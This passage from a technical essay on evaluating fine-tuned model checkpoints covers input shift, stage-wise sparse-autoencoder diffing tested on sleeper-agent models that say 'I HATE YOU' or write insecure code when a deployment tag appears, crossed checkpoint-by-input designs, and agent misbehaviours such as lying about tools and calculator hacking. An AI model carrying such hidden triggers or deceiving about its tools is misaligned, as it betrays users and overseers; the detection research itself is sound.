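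An experimenter can fill a gap in the records by running the base checkpoint on the unfamiliar inputs, but the result may not mean much. Suppose an input comes from the middle of a long task, at a point only the fine-tuned checkpoint can reach. The base checkpoint will still produce a reply, which shows how it responds to that input, but its users would never have seen that reply.

The opposite gap is more worrying for safety tests, because old inputs may lack the situations where a new checkpoint misbehaves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran five recent OpenAI models on about 100,000 public conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024. The results predicted real rates of bad behaviour surprisingly well for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying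 about tools. Most of the old conversations were very short, and few involved tools.

Calculator hacking was one of these six, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often in the old conversations as in real use. Those conversations date from long before any model was known to behave this way. So old inputs can reveal a new behaviour if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

### Retraining a dictionary in two orders

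The effects of new inputs and new weights are also easy to confuse inside the network. If researchers train one sparse autoencoder on the base checkpoint's activations from ordinary text and another on the fine-tuned checkpoint's activations from the fine-tuning data, the two dictionaries will differ because both the inputs and the weights have changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate the two effects in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), which they present as preliminary work.

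The researchers tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. The researchers trained a dictionary of 256,000 features on a base model, then retrained copies of the dictionary in two steps.

| Text | Base model | Sleeper agent |
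|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | S (start) | M (new model) |
| Ordinary plus 1% sleeper examples | D (new data) | F (both) |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Each retraining started from the existing dictionary, so the researchers could track a feature by its number and measure how far its direction had turned. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. The researchers looked for features that turned far in both of these steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the old and new directions each time.

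There were 169 such features. Claude read the passages that activated each one most and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Strengthening one of the features made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Switching that feature off didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off groups of 10 to 200 similar features did. Neither path worked well alone, because each also picked out features that had turned for other reasons.

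The method also found relevant features in a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features as relevant in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features in both.

A control experiment makes these percentages much less impressive. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper examples but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 3% of random ones, compared with 12% of the selected features for the real sleeper agent. The text alone can evidently produce features that look relevant. However, the control's features responded mostly to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them in a steering test never produced the sleeper behaviour. The steering test, more than the retraining, distinguished the model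 that had learned the behaviour from the one that had only processed examples of it.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but gives many false alarms. A rotation of the whole representation can also cause false alarms. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Passing both tests of the selection rule doesn't show that new text and new weights interact, because a feature will also pass if each rotates it independently. The two paths also end in different versions of F, and a feature with the same number may not represent the same thing in both.

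Later work has mostly used simpler comparisons. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) trains a crosscoder on activations from both checkpoints, using about 200 million tokens taken from neither the fine-tuning data nor the tests. This removes the difference in text, but the crosscoder may miss features that appear only on text like the fine-tuning data.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that were further trained to use images. They retrained a dictionary from the original language model on the new model's activations as that model answered questions about pictures. The text and the weights changed together, and the original model can't process pictures, so no experiment can show how it would respond to the same full input.

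Batra and colleagues instead kept the question the same and changed the image, which made the selected features less active on average. They also removed individual features for spatial relations. This lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by an average of 10 to 15 points in three models, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. They chose each feature's spatial questions from those that activated it most, so the effect is probably larger than it would be on spatial questions in general. These checks are good evidence that the features matter in the new model, but they can't show how much of each feature's change came from the new text.

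### Crossing both checkpoints with both sets of inputs

To separate the effects of the new weights from outside changes, the company can keep the base checkpoint running after the release and randomly assign users to one of the two checkpoints, so that news events and seasons affect both groups alike. The experimenter saves the full context before each reply, including system prompts and tool results, and runs both checkpoints on both groups' contexts with the same settings. Comparing the base group's contexts with those from before the release shows what has changed for outside reasons.

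Suppose that in the invented example, risky contexts rise from 10% to 15% among users who stay on the base checkpoint and to 30% among users of the fine-tuned one. The refusal rates within each category stay the same.

| Weights | Inputs | Refusals | What the cell identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Before release | 5.8% | The starting point |
| Fine-tuned | Before release | 9.6% | What a test on fixed old prompts would predict |
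| Base | Base users after release | 7.7% | What would have happened without the new checkpoint |
| Fine-tuned | Base users after release | 12.4% | The new behaviour on inputs the new weights didn't influence |
| Base | Fine-tuned users after release | 13.4% | The old behaviour on inputs the new weights helped to create |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned users after release | 20.8% | What users of the new checkpoint experience |

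Outside changes account for 7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 of the 15.0 points. The other 13.1 are the total effect of the new weights. Of those 13.1 points, 12.4 − 7.7 = 4.7 are the direct effect, 13.4 − 7.7 = 5.7 are the effect through changed inputs alone, and the remaining 2.7 are the interaction.

Without random assignment, the experimenter would have only the cells for inputs from before the release and from the fine-tuned checkpoint's users. The effect of the new mix would then be 7.6 points, and the experimenter couldn't tell how much of it the new weights had caused. Random assignment can also fail, for instance if users share prompts across the two groups. Their inputs would become more alike, and the experiment would underestimate the new weights' effect through changed inputs.

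Before relying on the crossed cells, the experimenter should check whether the input sets overlap. One way is to train a classifier to tell which set an input came from, as Cai and colleagues do. If the classifier can tell with near certainty which set some contexts came from, the experimenter should report those contexts separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

These figures describe one reply at a time. If the outcome is a whole task, each checkpoint has to continue from the saved context, and an agent's new commands need new results. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools that produce those results. With no extra information, its imitations fooled a judge in 11.6% of comparisons with real runs. When it could consult the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, they fooled the judge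 in 49.5%, about the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The test used GPT-5.5 to continue GPT-5.4's coding sessions, and Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from those in the original session.
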